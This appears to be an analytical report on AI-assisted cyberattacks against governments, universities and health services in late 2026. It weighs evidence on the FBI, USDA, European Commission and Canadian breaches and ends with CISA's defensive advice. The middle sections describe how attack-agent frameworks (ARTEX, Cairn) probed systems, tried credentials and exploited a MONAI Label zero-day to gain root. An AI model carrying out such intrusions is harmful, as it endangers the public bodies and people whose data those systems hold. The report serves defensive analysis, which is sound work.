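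Sabin points out that a breach of NCIC does not necessarily mean hackers copied the whole database. They may have viewed a few records through one police force's account, or they may have reached the central servers. The first would call for better control of users' logins, and the second for repairs to the FBI's own systems.

Altering records could also cause harm. Deleting a warrant would help a fugitive, and adding a false one could lead to the arrest of an innocent driver. The FBI's rules offer some protection against false entries, because officers must verify an NCIC record with the agency that entered it before acting on it. This check cannot help with a deleted warrant, since the officer would have nothing to verify. Nobody has reported that the hackers changed any records.

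News reports describe the NCIC attack as the FBI's second breach in three months. In September the criminal group ShinyHunters defaced the bureau's job website and claimed to have stolen two terabytes of data, including personal information about employees and applicants. According to Sabin, the group never leaked the data, and police later arrested several people. Anthropic had found a suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters using AI agents in other thefts, but that is not evidence that anyone used them against the FBI. *FBI investigating apparent hack of a key criminal justice information database* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the bureau had also disclosed "suspicious activities" in March on an internal system for surveillance operations. If that was also a breach, the NCIC attack was at least the FBI's third that year.

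### The Agriculture Department's payment systems

Hackers breached the Agriculture Department in the same week as NCIC. Greig reports that the department had to take offline several systems that handle payments to and from farmers.

Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026), a story produced with AI tools, cites the New York Post for the claim that the attack "caused outages". Greig's account suggests that the department's own staff switched the systems off to contain the intruders. The two descriptions can both be accurate, but a deliberate shutdown is a different problem from hackers disabling the systems, which the department would then have needed to repair.

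According to Skinner, the department reported a cybersecurity incident. The published accounts do not mention stolen money or redirected payments, how staff noticed the intrusion, or how long farmers had to wait. A payment system usually holds bank details, so the department would need to find out whether the hackers had copied or altered them before it could safely switch the system back on.

### How confident the officials are

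The officials were not equally sure about the three breaches, and some of them gave separate answers about the attackers and the tool:

| Breached system | Were the hackers linked to China? | Did they use ARTEX? |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source intelligence system | Officials are "quite confident" | Reported in November; the December story links the tool to the breach, with no separate confidence given |
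| NCIC | Likely, according to officials and outside experts | Likely, according to the same people |
| Agriculture Department | Likely, according to some officials and experts | Likely, according to the same people |

The strongest claims therefore concern who attacked the intelligence system rather than whether AI was involved. ThreatRoundup noted on 25 November that neither the CIA nor ODNI had confirmed the earlier reports about ARTEX. The Times wrote in December that officials had become more confident about who the attackers were since those first reports, but no official has publicly explained why.

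Some headlines left out the uncertainty. Constantin (2026) reports only that officials believe hackers tied to China are "most likely" responsible, but the article is headlined *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems*.

Inquisitr also repeats the New York Post's view that the use of ARTEX in all three attacks was a major sign of Chinese involvement. This is a weak argument, because North Korean and criminal groups also use the Chinese-made tool. Its use in three breaches within a few days might suggest that the same people were behind them, but even that is uncertain when so many groups have it. To identify those people, investigators would need other evidence, such as servers or habits they recognised from earlier Chinese operations. If they inferred China's involvement mainly from ARTEX, that conclusion would rest on the same evidence as their conclusion that the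 same people carried out all three attacks.

The officials may well have better evidence that they cannot release. Dakota Cary, who studies Chinese hacking at the Atlantic Council, told the Times that China's security services are often among the first to use a better hacking tool. That makes the officials' account plausible, but he was describing past behaviour, not these breaches.

Other companies' research does not supply the missing details. CrowdStrike's list of American targets in the October campaign, as quoted by IANS, names semiconductor, defence and think tank organisations but no federal agency. Microsoft has reported that Salt Typhoon uses the tool, and two years ago the US government blamed that group for a long intrusion into telephone networks that threatened FBI wiretap systems. No official quoted in these reports has said that Salt Typhoon returned to attack the FBI, though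 these facts could suggest it.

### SpyCloud's rented server

Constantin reports that SpyCloud, a security company in Texas, gave the Times research from a server that the hackers appeared to have rented. This could be the most useful evidence in the case, because it comes from outside the government and from the attackers' side. The best information about the attacks in Mexico and Taiwan came from similar finds.

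The server's value as evidence depends on what was on it. SpyCloud would first have to show that it belonged to the people who broke into the federal systems, and the word "appeared" suggests that this is a judgement. A copy of ARTEX would show that they had the tool, but not where they had used it. Even a list of federal addresses would only show whom they wanted to attack. Records copied from a federal system, or the output of commands run inside one, would be much stronger evidence, and ARTEX's task history would be the most informative.

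Investigators can also misidentify who used a server, because hackers often rent servers under false names and a group from one country can rent them in another. SpyCloud's research may therefore be stronger evidence about the use of ARTEX than about who gave the orders.

### China's denial and the American response

Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, said that China opposed spreading disinformation "for political purposes" and using cybersecurity to smear the country. He also called for new international rules on AI and cybersecurity. China has denied many earlier accusations in similar terms. He did not discuss any of the three breaches in detail, and neither side has published evidence that outsiders could check.

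The US government has made no formal attribution. Officials who speak to a newspaper don't have to defend their claims, but a formal attribution would commit the government to a position and usually comes with some supporting detail. President Trump seemed uninterested in pressing the matter. He said of the recent disruptions, "It's life", and told Fox News shortly before a November summit with President Xi Jinping that the United States and China spied on each other. The lack of an attribution may reflect an unfinished investigation, diplomatic caution or both.

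### What the AI may have done

Officials told the Times that AI had most likely let the hackers carry out several intrusions in quick succession. Two of the breaches fall in the same week, and the third became public a few days later. However, the date a breach is discovered is weak evidence of when it began, and the hackers may have entered one system weeks before the others. Several teams could also have attacked different agencies at the same time without AI.

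If ARTEX worked as it did elsewhere, its agents probably searched for weaknesses and tried to exploit them while a person chose the targets. That would fit the Times' remark that the activity may have been little more than the opportunistic probing seen in earlier campaigns. If so, the hackers might have attacked many agencies and breached the few with a suitable weakness. The CIA may then have been breached by chance rather than as the main target of a careful operation.

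Joe Lin, chief executive of the American hacking company Twenty, said that attackers who use such tools are "trading off on stealth" and "trading off on depth". The limited exposure reported at the CIA would be consistent with either a fast, shallow attack or an ordinary one that staff discovered early. Without logs or recovered files, outsiders cannot tell how large a role AI played in these breaches, from advising the attackers to running most of the intrusion.

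The FBI's notice of 5 December adds little about the three cases, though its mention of law enforcement as a target could refer to NCIC. The FBI based its description of ARTEX on its own investigations and on reports from victims, so it may have drawn on the breach of its own database, though it does not say so. Its notice of 13 November cannot be evidence about the reported attack on NCIC, because it came out six days earlier.

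### Other breaches disclosed that autumn

*CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) lists several other federal bodies that had recently disclosed breaches. Some of the details below come from the headlines of stories it links to.

| Federal body | What happened | Reported evidence of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Department | A breach exposed sensitive data on 3 million people | None |
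| Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury | It took systems offline after a cyber incident | None |
| Transportation Department | A cyberattack in October, connected with its Motus system and the company Senture | None |
| Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), part of the Justice Department | Ransomware hit a system with information about targets of investigations in August | None |
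| Federal bankruptcy courts | In October, hackers took down a platform that all of these courts use | None |

Greig mentions these five cases to show how many incidents the government was facing when CISA published its alert. He does not write that attackers used AI in any of them, though a reader who skims the article could easily think they did.

FinCEN collects banks' reports of suspicious transactions, which would interest both criminals and spies. The FinCEN case is especially easy to misread because The Record's story about it also mentions ARTEX. ThreatRoundup's summary makes clear that this part of the story concerns the intelligence system. The two incidents became public at about the same time, but that does not mean they had the same cause.

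The ATF attack, which the agency called a "major incident", took place in August, when criminals were only beginning to use ARTEX. A link to The Record's coverage names Qilin, a ransomware group that had been attacking organisations for years before ARTEX existed. Criminals could carry out such an attack without an AI agent, and nothing in Greig's accounts suggests that they used one.

The attack on the bankruptcy courts did not need AI to cause wide disruption either, because all of the courts relied on one platform and taking it down affected them all. A shared platform costs less and is easier to maintain than dozens of separate ones, but the courts need another way to accept filings when it fails.

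The weakness at the Transportation Department may have been in a contractor's system. Motus is the department's registration system for trucking and bus companies, and Senture runs call centres for government agencies. Call centre staff usually need access to the records they discuss with callers, but the connection between Motus and Senture does not prove that the hackers entered through Senture.

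AI use cannot be ruled out in the five breaches, since agencies may have found evidence that they have not released. These cases belong in a separate category because public evidence is missing, and some may be reclassified later.

### Outages blamed on technical faults

In mid-November, a wave of outages hit private companies and federal agencies. Skinner mentions Microsoft's platforms, the Agriculture Department and the National Security Agency (NSA), and Sabin adds the Federal Aviation Administration. ABC News reported that Trump administration officials attributed the outages to routine work to upgrade computers and fix vulnerabilities, not a cyberattack.

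Starks later reported a growing consensus that patching flaws discovered by AI had helped cause the outages. If this is right, AI contributed to the outages through the defenders' work. With more fixes to install, staff had less time to test each one. A fix that works on most computers can still break an old program that relied on the software's previous behaviour.

The explanation is plausible because the outages affected unrelated organisations at about the same time. A faulty update to a widely used product would produce that pattern, whereas a hacker would normally have to break into each organisation separately or enter through a common supplier. But officials had a political reason to reassure the public, and the explanation may not apply to every outage.

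The Agriculture Department is the clearest exception, because it reported a cybersecurity incident. Anyone who found its payment website down that week could not have told from the outage alone whether a patch had failed, hackers had damaged the system or staff had switched it off.

Reports differ on whether the NSA was breached. Starks includes it in "a series of intrusions affecting U.S. security agencies", while Sabin and Skinner describe an outage. The Record reported on 20 November that the agency had resumed normal operations after disruptions to its internal network. Without further evidence of a break-in, the NSA case should be classed as an outage.

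The Associated Press found no immediate indication that the NCIC attack was connected to the outages. The confusion may still have helped the hackers, since staff restoring systems have less time to investigate alarms. This is speculation, but the risk is a good reason for an agency to keep someone watching for intruders during an outage.

### CISA's undisclosed count

CISA has not said how many incidents it meant by "numerous" in its alert of 30 November. When Greig asked how many federal agencies were affected, a spokesperson declined to elaborate. Pavithran writes that CISA also declined to comment on the Times report.

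"Numerous incidents" could mean a dozen or several hundred. Some may have been failed attempts, and one compromised supplier could have caused incidents at many agencies. CISA did not separate attempts from breaches or say how many incidents occurred at each level of government.

The alert probably does not cover the breach of the intelligence system, because it refers to "Federal Civilian Executive Branch" agencies, a term that normally excludes the intelligence agencies, the military and the courts. NCIC and the Agriculture Department fall within CISA's usual remit and may be among the incidents in the alert, but CISA has not confirmed this. The alert is therefore not official confirmation of the three breaches the Times reported.

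CISA has a good reason not to name victims, because doing so could show attackers which of their intrusions it had discovered. Monthly totals, with attempts and breaches counted separately, would reveal much less, and outsiders could use them to see whether the problem was growing and whether defences were improving.

The other available numbers are poor substitutes. Companies that help victims recover from attacks told Reuters that they had seen 30 to 100 per cent more breaches in the previous month than a year earlier. They did not establish how much of the increase was due to AI, and their customers are not a random sample of organisations.

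Patel gave a figure that appears to contradict them, saying that intrusions were "down 36% based on FBI caseload" compared with the previous administration. But caseload depends on how many staff the FBI has as well as on how many intrusions occur, so it can fall even if intrusions do not. The bureau had lost a significant number of employees, and an NPR report cited by Sabin estimated that its field offices had filled only 50 to 60 per cent of their counterintelligence posts.

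### Defences at the breached agencies

Separating classified from unclassified networks, the strictest form of segmentation, was the defence that most clearly worked. If the sources are right, the hackers who entered the intelligence system could not use it to reach the CIA's secrets.

Such separation is much harder for the systems the hackers entered. Bernstein said that open-source networks are difficult to secure because they must stay open to the public internet. NCIC has to answer queries from police forces across the country, and farmers need to reach the payment systems. The CIA could reduce the value of a future theft by storing analysts' searches separately from the public material and deleting old searches. The FBI could limit how many records one police account can retrieve in an hour. The published reports do not establish whether either agency was already taking these measures.

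How the hackers got in is also unknown. ThreatRoundup noted that nobody had published the entry route, the software flaw or any indicators of compromise for the intelligence system. Constantin writes that ARTEX typically bombards targets with exploits for known, unpatched flaws. It is therefore reasonable to suspect slow patching, but the FBI has also seen ARTEX's users enter networks with stolen passwords and through suppliers.

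CISA's three-day patching deadline was not yet compulsory when the three breaches happened, and the intelligence system may have been exempt from it. If investigators find that the hackers used a flaw for which a fix was available, the breaches will strongly support the case for the deadline.

The FBI seems to have detected its breach fairly quickly if the hackers first got in on 19 November. Reporters had the story within about a day, so the bureau must have noticed something by then. But 19 November could also be the day staff discovered an older intrusion. Microsoft warns that ARTEX can move from first exploring a target to lasting administrator access "in a matter of minutes", depending on the setup and the target's defences. Same-day discovery of such a fast attack can limit the theft but comes too late to prevent the break-in.

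The Agriculture Department contained its intrusion by shutting systems down. This is often the right decision, but the shutdown also stopped a service that people depended on. Chris Grove of the security company Nozomi Networks told Sabin that agencies must both try to prevent attacks and make sure critical services can withstand disruption. For a payment system, this could mean having a separate way to send urgent payments while the main system is offline. The reports don't mention any equivalent of the manual pump control that Braham's water workers fell back on.

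Other agencies probably have weaknesses too. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found earlier in 2026 that 13 of 24 major agencies had reported significant deficiencies or material weaknesses in their information system controls. Sabin does not list the 13, so the finding cannot show that poor controls caused any of the three breaches. But it suggests that a tool that tries many agencies would eventually find one it could break into.

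Other public bodies would benefit most from knowing how the hackers entered and what they left behind. The FBI has not connected any of the internet addresses in its December notice with a particular federal breach. A state police force that uses NCIC can search its logs for those addresses, but finding none would not rule out that the hackers who attacked the FBI entered its network too, because they may have used other servers.

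## Other governments, universities and health services, October to December 2026

The American officials who linked AI to particular federal breaches spoke anonymously, and CISA confirmed AI-assisted attacks without naming a victim. The European Commission and the Canadian government were more open that autumn, acknowledging that attackers had used AI, or appeared to have used it, against their own networks, though neither explained how the attackers got in. Amazon published a report that described attacks on Asian universities almost step by step but did not name the universities.

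### The European Commission

The European Commission, the European Union's executive body, noticed the first signs of an attack on 22 October 2026. An initial investigation confirmed the attack four days later, according to Xinhua's *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack in October* (2026). The attack became public on 19 November, when Politico reported it and the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, confirmed it.

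The disruption mainly affected staff administration tools. *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on internal systems* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that officials could not use Sysper, the system for salaries, leave and timesheets, for several days. MyPMO, which handles medical expense claims, also had problems, while Outlook email reportedly kept working. *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026) reports that translation services were also affected and that the disruption lasted more than ten days.

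The Commission caused at least part of this disruption itself. Regnier said it had taken several applications offline as a precaution and had since restored most of them. He did not say whether the attackers had damaged anything, so the length of the outage is a poor measure of their success. The Agriculture Department's shutdown in Washington left the same uncertainty, but it deprived farmers of a service, while the Commission's outage mostly inconvenienced its own employees.

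Regnier confirmed that the attackers had used a publicly available AI tool but declined to identify it. Few other victims have publicly confirmed that their attackers used AI. An unnamed EU official, the only source for the tool's name, told Politico that it was ARTEX and that CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, had identified it. CERT-EU could well have recognised ARTEX, because the framework sometimes leaves its name in files and web traffic.

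That kind of trace would not show how much the agents did. Regnier called the attack an "AI-generated cyber campaign", which could describe anything from a person running AI-written scripts to agents that carried out most of the intrusion. If the tool was ARTEX, agents probably at least searched for weaknesses, since that is the framework's main purpose.

Shaun Williams of the security company SentinelOne thought the choice of tool mattered less than how easy such tools are to get. He told Martin that they let attackers exploit weaknesses in internet-facing devices faster, more cheaply and with less skill. This is reasonable as a general point, but the weakness in the Commission's own systems remains unknown. The Commission had disclosed two other breaches in 2026, one involving Ivanti software in January and one in its cloud infrastructure in March. Officials have not linked either to the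 October attack.

Four weeks after the first signs, Regnier said the Commission had contained many elements of the campaign. He would not confirm that the attack was over or estimate its scale. He also said investigators knew of no ransom demand and had found no evidence of "a data breach affecting Commission staff as a whole".

That wording did not rule out a smaller breach, or one that affected people outside the staff. On 23 November, ABC News' *European Commission warns EU Academy users of data leak after AI-driven cyberattack* (2026) reported that the Commission was warning users of EU Academy, its online learning site, about a leak. *European Commission Uncovers Data Breach in Cyberattack Investigation* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that the attack had exposed users' names and email addresses and that the Commission had suspended access to the site.

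Regnier's statement and the later warning can both be accurate, because the Academy also serves people who do not work for the Commission. Names and email addresses would help a fraudster write a convincing message that appears to come from the Academy, but they are far less sensitive than the salary and medical information in Sysper and MyPMO. The Commission has not reported that the attackers copied any salary or medical information from those systems.

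The Commission had told reporters on 19 November that it had already notified the people affected. The Academy leak became public four days later, so investigators probably discovered it, or at least understood its extent, only after that statement. An early statement that investigators have found no evidence of a breach covers only what they have examined so far, and in this case they had been working for less than a month.

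### The Canadian government

Canada disclosed its incidents on the evening of 30 November. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Statement from the Office of the Chief Information Officer* (2026), the government had detected unauthorised activity in its networks over several weeks, apparently by attackers using AI-enabled tools. Other organisations in Canada and abroad had detected similar incidents.

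The word "appears" makes this a weaker confirmation than Regnier's. The government did not name a tool or an attacker in the statement, or explain why it suspected AI. Its cybersecurity agency, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, could have recognised a known framework or inferred AI from the speed and variety of the attempts, which would be much weaker evidence.

On 1 December, Prime Minister Mark Carney said there had been "some data compromise" (Caruso-Moro, *Canada targeted in cyberattack, PM Carney says some data compromised*, 2026). On 3 December, the Cyber Centre described one "serious breach" involving export control data and said it knew of no other incident in which attackers had compromised information (The Canadian Press, *Cybersecurity centre reports no new breaches from apparent attack on federal networks*, 2026).

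One breach can still do a lot of damage. Governments use export controls to decide who may buy goods such as weapons parts and advanced electronics, so companies applying for permits must describe their products and customers. A foreign intelligence service could use those applications to learn what each firm makes and for whom. A competitor would also be interested in this information, so the type of data stolen is not enough to establish who took it.

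The government warned that it might take some public web pages and services offline to install security patches. This suggests that it suspected public-facing software had flaws that could already be fixed.

The warning also meant that Canadians who found a government page missing in December knew that a deliberate shutdown was a likely explanation, unlike Americans during the November outages. ABC News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack, warns some services may go offline* (2026) had reported the warning abroad by the next morning.

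In the same statement, the government called its defence tools "world-class" and said they were designed to detect and block malicious activity. The government found the intruders, so the tools evidently did some of the detection, but they did not block the theft or exposure of the export records.

Greig reports that Canadian cyber officials had dealt with incidents in which attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access to cloud systems in under three hours. This figure may not be independent, because it closely matches Microsoft's for Storm-0940 and the officials may have been describing the same campaign or repeating the same source. The report also doesn't show that any of those cloud systems belonged to the federal government.

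### Ghana and the United Kingdom

Two other governments reported incidents in the same few days, but neither should be counted as AI-assisted on present evidence. Greig mentions an incident involving Ghana's financial system alongside the Canadian one but gives no sign that the attackers in the Ghanaian case used AI. The British government took services offline after what a headline in The Record on 27 November called a "cyber incident" at the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits. The headline does not mention AI either.

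Greig also writes that dozens of countries have reported AI-assisted attacks on government systems and banks. The stories he links to there cover only the European Commission, South Korean banks and companies in Japan. There may be many more cases, but any count of affected governments should wait for a list of them.

### Amazon's evidence on the universities

On 10 September 2026, Amazon's threat intelligence team found a server on the open internet running Cairn, the open-source attack framework. The server had no password, so the researchers could read what the operator had asked for and what the agents had done. *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day* (Greig, 2026) describes in detail the report Amazon published in November.

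The records covered about 48 hours of work against universities in East Asia outside mainland China, according to IANS's *AI agents linked to China exploited Medical Software Zero-Day* (2026). The operator gave the agents the internet addresses of university machines and asked them to find a way to run commands on those machines. CJ Moses, a security chief at Amazon, said the agents then planned, acted and adjusted "without the operator choosing each next step".

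Most of the agents' attempts failed. In one, they took 148 actions over 16 hours without success, including trying to exploit Log4Shell, a flaw made public in 2021 in widely used logging software. In another, they spent more than six hours testing over 30,000 combinations of usernames and passwords for 80 real accounts.

The long attempt averaged one action every six and a half minutes, a pace a person could easily match for an hour or two. Few people could keep it up for 16 hours, though, and an operator who doesn't have to sit through the failures can tolerate many more of them.

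The agents succeeded when they found MONAI Label on one of the servers. Researchers use this open-source program to label medical images with the help of AI. The agents mapped its API, the interface for other programs, and found a path traversal flaw in the part that accepts uploaded files. This kind of flaw lets an outsider read or write files outside the intended folder. The agents went from mapping the API to writing files anywhere on the server in about 11 minutes. They later gained root access, or complete control of the machine.

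There is direct evidence of a break-in at only one university, although some headlines and summaries mention "several universities". Greig writes that the attacker used the same flaw to breach a second university. Bureau of AI's *China-linked actor's AI agents on Cairn exploited a MONAI Label zero-day* more cautiously says that Amazon inferred this. The operator had directed the agents through a tunnel, a concealed connection that already led into the second university's network. If that is right, somebody had opened a way in before these agents began work there, and a person may have done more of the second intrusion than of the first.

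### Amazon's confidence in its conclusions

Amazon had high confidence that the flaw was a zero-day, but only moderate confidence that the attacker had links to China. Headlines that simply blame "Chinese hackers" omit that uncertainty.

The link to China depends partly on the operator's use of simplified Chinese and the server's time zone. An attacker can imitate both, as with the office hours in the GTG-1002 case. Amazon did not connect the activity to any known group, so moderate confidence seems about right.

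The judgement that the flaw was a zero-day has better support. Amazon's team looked for a fix, a published warning or any earlier mention of the flaw in vulnerability databases and found none. Someone, such as a seller of secret exploits, could have known about it privately, but it would still have been a zero-day because the university had no fix to install.

Later events support the judgement too. After Amazon contacted MONAI Label's developers, they published an advisory that rated the flaw critical in version 0.8.5 and earlier. Constantin (2026), in *Hackers’ AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says*, reports that CISA then listed the flaw and told federal agencies to patch it. The flaw is certainly real, but the claim that the agents discovered it themselves still depends on Amazon's reading of the server's records. Those records are good evidence because they include the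 agents' output while they were examining the program. A finished exploit recovered from a victim's server would be much weaker evidence of who found the flaw.

Reports disagree on whether a fix exists. Greig writes that the developers fixed the bug, whereas The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026) states that no patched release exists. Bureau of AI reports that the developers will include the fix in the next release, which likely explains the disagreement. They may have corrected the source code but not yet published a new version. A skilled team could apply the correction by hand, but a research group that only installs finished releases would have to wait or take the program offline. Any federal agency that uses the program would face the same choice, which is the gap in CISA's directive that the law firm Wiley identified in June.

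CISA and Britain's NCSC hold that agentic frameworks add speed and scale but no new techniques, and the techniques in this case were not new. Attackers have exploited path traversal for decades, and human experts have always found zero-days. But an expert would rarely spend time on a specialised program for labelling scans when a flaw in a popular browser or email server would give access to far more systems, whereas the agents examined the program simply because it was there. A university that had followed all the advice about known flaws would still have been vulnerable to the agents, as would any other public body with unusual software exposed to the internet.

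In September, Gambit Security described criminals using Cairn to break into online retailers. Gambit's Eyal Sela considers Cairn more significant than ARTEX. He told Greig that Cairn is less predictable because its design contains no fixed structure for hacking, which may explain why the agents kept looking after the standard attacks failed. But Sela is judging the tool's potential, and attackers have so far used ARTEX in far more of the documented intrusions.

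### Why campus networks are hard to defend

A university cannot bar outsiders from its network, as most organisations can, because its work depends on visiting researchers, partners in other countries and students who bring their own computers. Thousands of people arrive and leave every year, and each needs an account that the university should close when they go.

Control is also spread out. A laboratory with its own research grant can buy a server, install the software it needs and open it to colleagues elsewhere without asking the central IT department. A specialised imaging tool is the kind of program a laboratory might install this way. When the student who set up the server graduates, it may keep running with nobody responsible for it. The central staff can't patch or disconnect a machine they don't know about. Even when they do know about it, the professor in charge may refuse to interrupt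 an experiment.

Universities also make usernames easy to find by publishing staff directories for students, journalists and other researchers. The published reports do not explain how the attackers got their 80 real usernames, but a directory would have been enough.

Even so, the ordinary defences worked fairly well in this case. The agents spent hours on familiar weaknesses without success, although they exploited an obscure program in minutes. They tried an average of about 375 passwords for each username, and none worked. Good passwords could explain that, as could a system that locks an account after a few failures or asks for a second proof of identity. An attempt to exploit Log4Shell also failed, presumably because somebody had installed the fix or the server did not run the affected software.

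Moving the program off the open internet could have closed that last route, which no patch could have done. A university can put research tools behind a VPN, so that outside colleagues have to log in before reaching them. It can also give each program few permissions and separate research machines from payroll and student records. These measures suit a university better than closing the whole network, because laboratories can stay fairly open if a break-in there does not spread. The university still has to find all its servers first.

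Monitoring would have worked better against some parts of the attack than others. Moses said that an agent which finds and exploits a zero-day in minutes finishes "faster than many security operations centers can manually triage an alert". That is true of the 11 minutes, but six hours of failed logins and 16 hours of probing are very visible. A system that automatically blocked the source of such traffic might have stopped the agents before they reached MONAI Label, if that traffic came first and from the same address.

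Most universities do not have staff watching alerts at night. Amazon learned of the intrusions because the attacker left a server open, and then worked with a government partner to notify the victims. Amazon has not said whether either university had already noticed anything.

### Health services

The software in the university case was medical, as the headline of Kovacs (2026), in *Amazon*, emphasises, but the victims were universities. Nobody has reported that the attackers took patients' scans or interfered with treatment. The case is still a warning for hospitals, because any hospital that runs an affected version of MONAI Label has the same flaw, and a teaching hospital may share a network with a university whose researchers installed the software.

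The Mexican campaign, which continued into February 2026, provides firmer evidence of harm to public health bodies. In this documented AI-assisted campaign, the attacker stole Jalisco's patient records, though health services do not seem to have been the attacker's main interest.

The evidence from the autumn is much thinner. The FBI's notice of 13 November includes healthcare in its list of sectors where attackers had used ARTEX. This is good evidence that the FBI had learned of attackers aiming the tool at some healthcare organisations. The list does not show how many there were, in which countries, whether they were public hospitals, private clinics, insurers or drug companies, or whether patients lost data or care. Martin overstates the notice's breadth by writing of "dozens of critical sectors", whereas the FBI listed ten, including government.

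CISA's alert of 30 November might also cover hospitals. It reports incidents at critical infrastructure organisations, which in the United States include healthcare, but doesn't break the incidents down by sector. Together, the two official statements make it likely that AI-assisted attackers have at least tried to enter American hospitals, but they aren't enough to support a claim about any particular hospital.

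Acronis describes Taiwan's emergency services, which may include ambulances, as a target of AI agents, but the attacks did not necessarily succeed. The European Commission's trouble with MyPMO disrupted something close to health insurance. Staff could not claim back medical expenses as usual, though the problem did not affect their care.

Hospitals may have suffered AI-assisted attacks that nobody identified as such. A hospital that discovers an intrusion first has to keep treating patients, then find out whose records the attackers saw, and neither task depends much on whether the attackers used an AI agent. Unless evidence turns up elsewhere, an AI-assisted attack on a hospital will probably be counted as an ordinary one.

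### How soon each institution told the public

Victims and researchers took from a day to more than two months to disclose these incidents. The intervals below start from different events, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Victim | Time until the case became public | Who made it public | What remained undisclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI crime database | 1 day after the reported attack | CNN; the FBI's director confirmed an investigation 4 days later | Who did it and what they took |
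| European Commission | 28 days after detection | Politico; the Commission confirmed it the same day | The tool, the way in and the scale |
| Canadian government | Several weeks after the first detections | The government | The tool and the way in |
| Taiwanese government | About 6 weeks after the attack | Financial Times and Dream; the ministry confirmed it the next day | Which agencies |
| Mexican public bodies | About 2 months after the first intrusion | Gambit Security and Bloomberg | Nearly everything; none of the nine confirmed a breach |
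| East Asian universities | About 10 weeks after Amazon found the server | Amazon | The universities and their country |

Canada seems to be the only victim in the table that announced its own incident. In the other cases, journalists or a company reported it first, and the victim then had to decide how much to confirm. The difference may depend more on who would notice the disruption than on a government's attitude to openness. Canada was about to take public pages offline and needed to explain why. The Commission's outage affected a personnel system, so employees knew about it but the public was less likely to notice.

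Asked why the Commission had not spoken earlier, Regnier said that publicising its countermeasures could make them less effective, and that there had been "no hiding whatsoever". The concern about countermeasures has some force in the first days, because intruders who learn that they are being watched may erase their traces or create another way back in, and the Commission needed four days to confirm the attack.

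The argument for secrecy is less persuasive for the weeks that followed, because the attackers could tell they had been noticed once the Commission switched off several applications. The Commission could also have announced the attack without describing its response, as Canada later did. By early November the attack was serious enough for the Commission's highest internal crisis body to hold an urgent meeting, according to Politico's reporting in The Brussels Times. A warning then could have helped ministries and city governments across Europe, and would have come about a week before the FBI published its notice on ARTEX. CERT-EU may have warned some of them privately, but probably not small towns.

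The delay also affected people whose data had leaked. EU Academy's users received their warning a month after the Commission detected the attack. During that month, they could not have known to distrust an email about their courses, and the Commission may not have known that they should.

Amazon took ten weeks to publish its report and named nobody, but the report gives other universities much more to act on than the confirmations from Brussels and Ottawa do. A network manager can use it to search for MONAI Label, take it off the internet and check whether accounts lock after repeated failed logins. The wait also gave the developers time to respond before other attackers learned of the flaw, although The Hacker News' account suggests that the developers still had no finished release.

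A government could borrow from that approach by publishing what kind of weakness let attackers in once it has repaired it, even if it withholds the department's name and the details of its defences. The Commission had not done so by 24 November, when the Academy leak was in the news. Canada's warning that it would take pages down for patching is a hint about its weakness, but other governments can't tell from it which software to check.

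## Official advice and the capacity to follow it, November and December 2026

On 30 November, the day Canada disclosed its incidents, CISA published its alert on agentic offensive frameworks, to which the Canadian Cyber Centre had contributed. Cornelißen (2026), in *CISA warnt vor KI-Angriffsframeworks*, points out that the alert contains no indicators that a network manager could search for. The alert also lists defences that CISA urged organisations to adopt immediately. According to Geller (2026), in *CISA shares advice for repelling agentic AI–fueled cyberattacks*, CISA's message was that the frameworks have made familiar protections more urgent without changing them. Few of the listed defences are controversial, but a town with one technician could not implement some of them.

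### Closing the ways in

CISA's first recommendation is to put fewer systems on the internet. An outsider cannot directly attack a machine that accepts no outside connections, so this protects even against flaws that nobody has found yet. The water controllers in Minnesota show why this is needed, because the public had no reason to connect to them. Disconnecting a machine costs almost nothing, but finding it is harder for a town that has no list of its equipment. An engineer who used to check the pumps from home will also have to drive to them again. Where a system must stay online, CISA asks for compensating controls, or substitute protections, such as a filter in front of an old web application.

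For patching, CISA refers all readers to the ranking in BOD 26-04, although that directive binds only civilian federal agencies. A small agency may gain more from the ranking than a large one, because it shows which fixes can wait. The attacker in the Mexican case had 20 exploits for publicly catalogued flaws, which shows why patching is needed. Staff must spend hours installing and testing fixes, often at night, and occasionally a fix breaks something. A town can avoid much of this work by renting software that the supplier updates, but it then depends on the supplier's security, as ConnectWise's customers did.

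CISA also wants multifactor authentication that resists phishing. A passkey or physical security key works only with the genuine website's address, so an attacker can't use a fake login page to capture anything useful. Organisations should also remove older login methods that let an attacker in with only a password. In Taiwan, one link between login systems required no second proof of identity, and the agents took over more than 85 accounts. A small office could probably give every employee a key within weeks. Old applications that can't use keys are harder to deal with, because the office has to replace them or put them behind a newer login page.

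### Limiting what intruders can reach

Multifactor authentication does not protect programs that sign in with their own credentials. CISA's advice on least privilege therefore includes public-facing appliances, such as VPN gateways, and service principals, which are the identities programs use in cloud services. Each should have access only to the internal resources it needs for its job.

In the ConnectWise compromise, the attackers used the company's applications to change administrators' roles in some customers' tenants. Narrower permissions would not have stopped the sign-ins but would probably have prevented some of those changes. Least privilege requires little new equipment, but somebody has to work out what access each program needs, and a mistake can stop a service. A small agency could start with the few accounts that control everything else and ask its suppliers to justify the rights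 they hold.

Segmentation takes more work. CISA accepts either physical boundaries (separate equipment) or logical ones (rules that control traffic on shared equipment). Either kind would have helped in Jalisco, where one intrusion spread across 20 agencies. But old programs often need open connections to many others, so staff have to map those connections before they can restrict them. That could take a state government years. A small water utility can begin with one boundary, between its office computers and its pump controls, and a strong login on the gateway that connects them.

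### Noticing an attack

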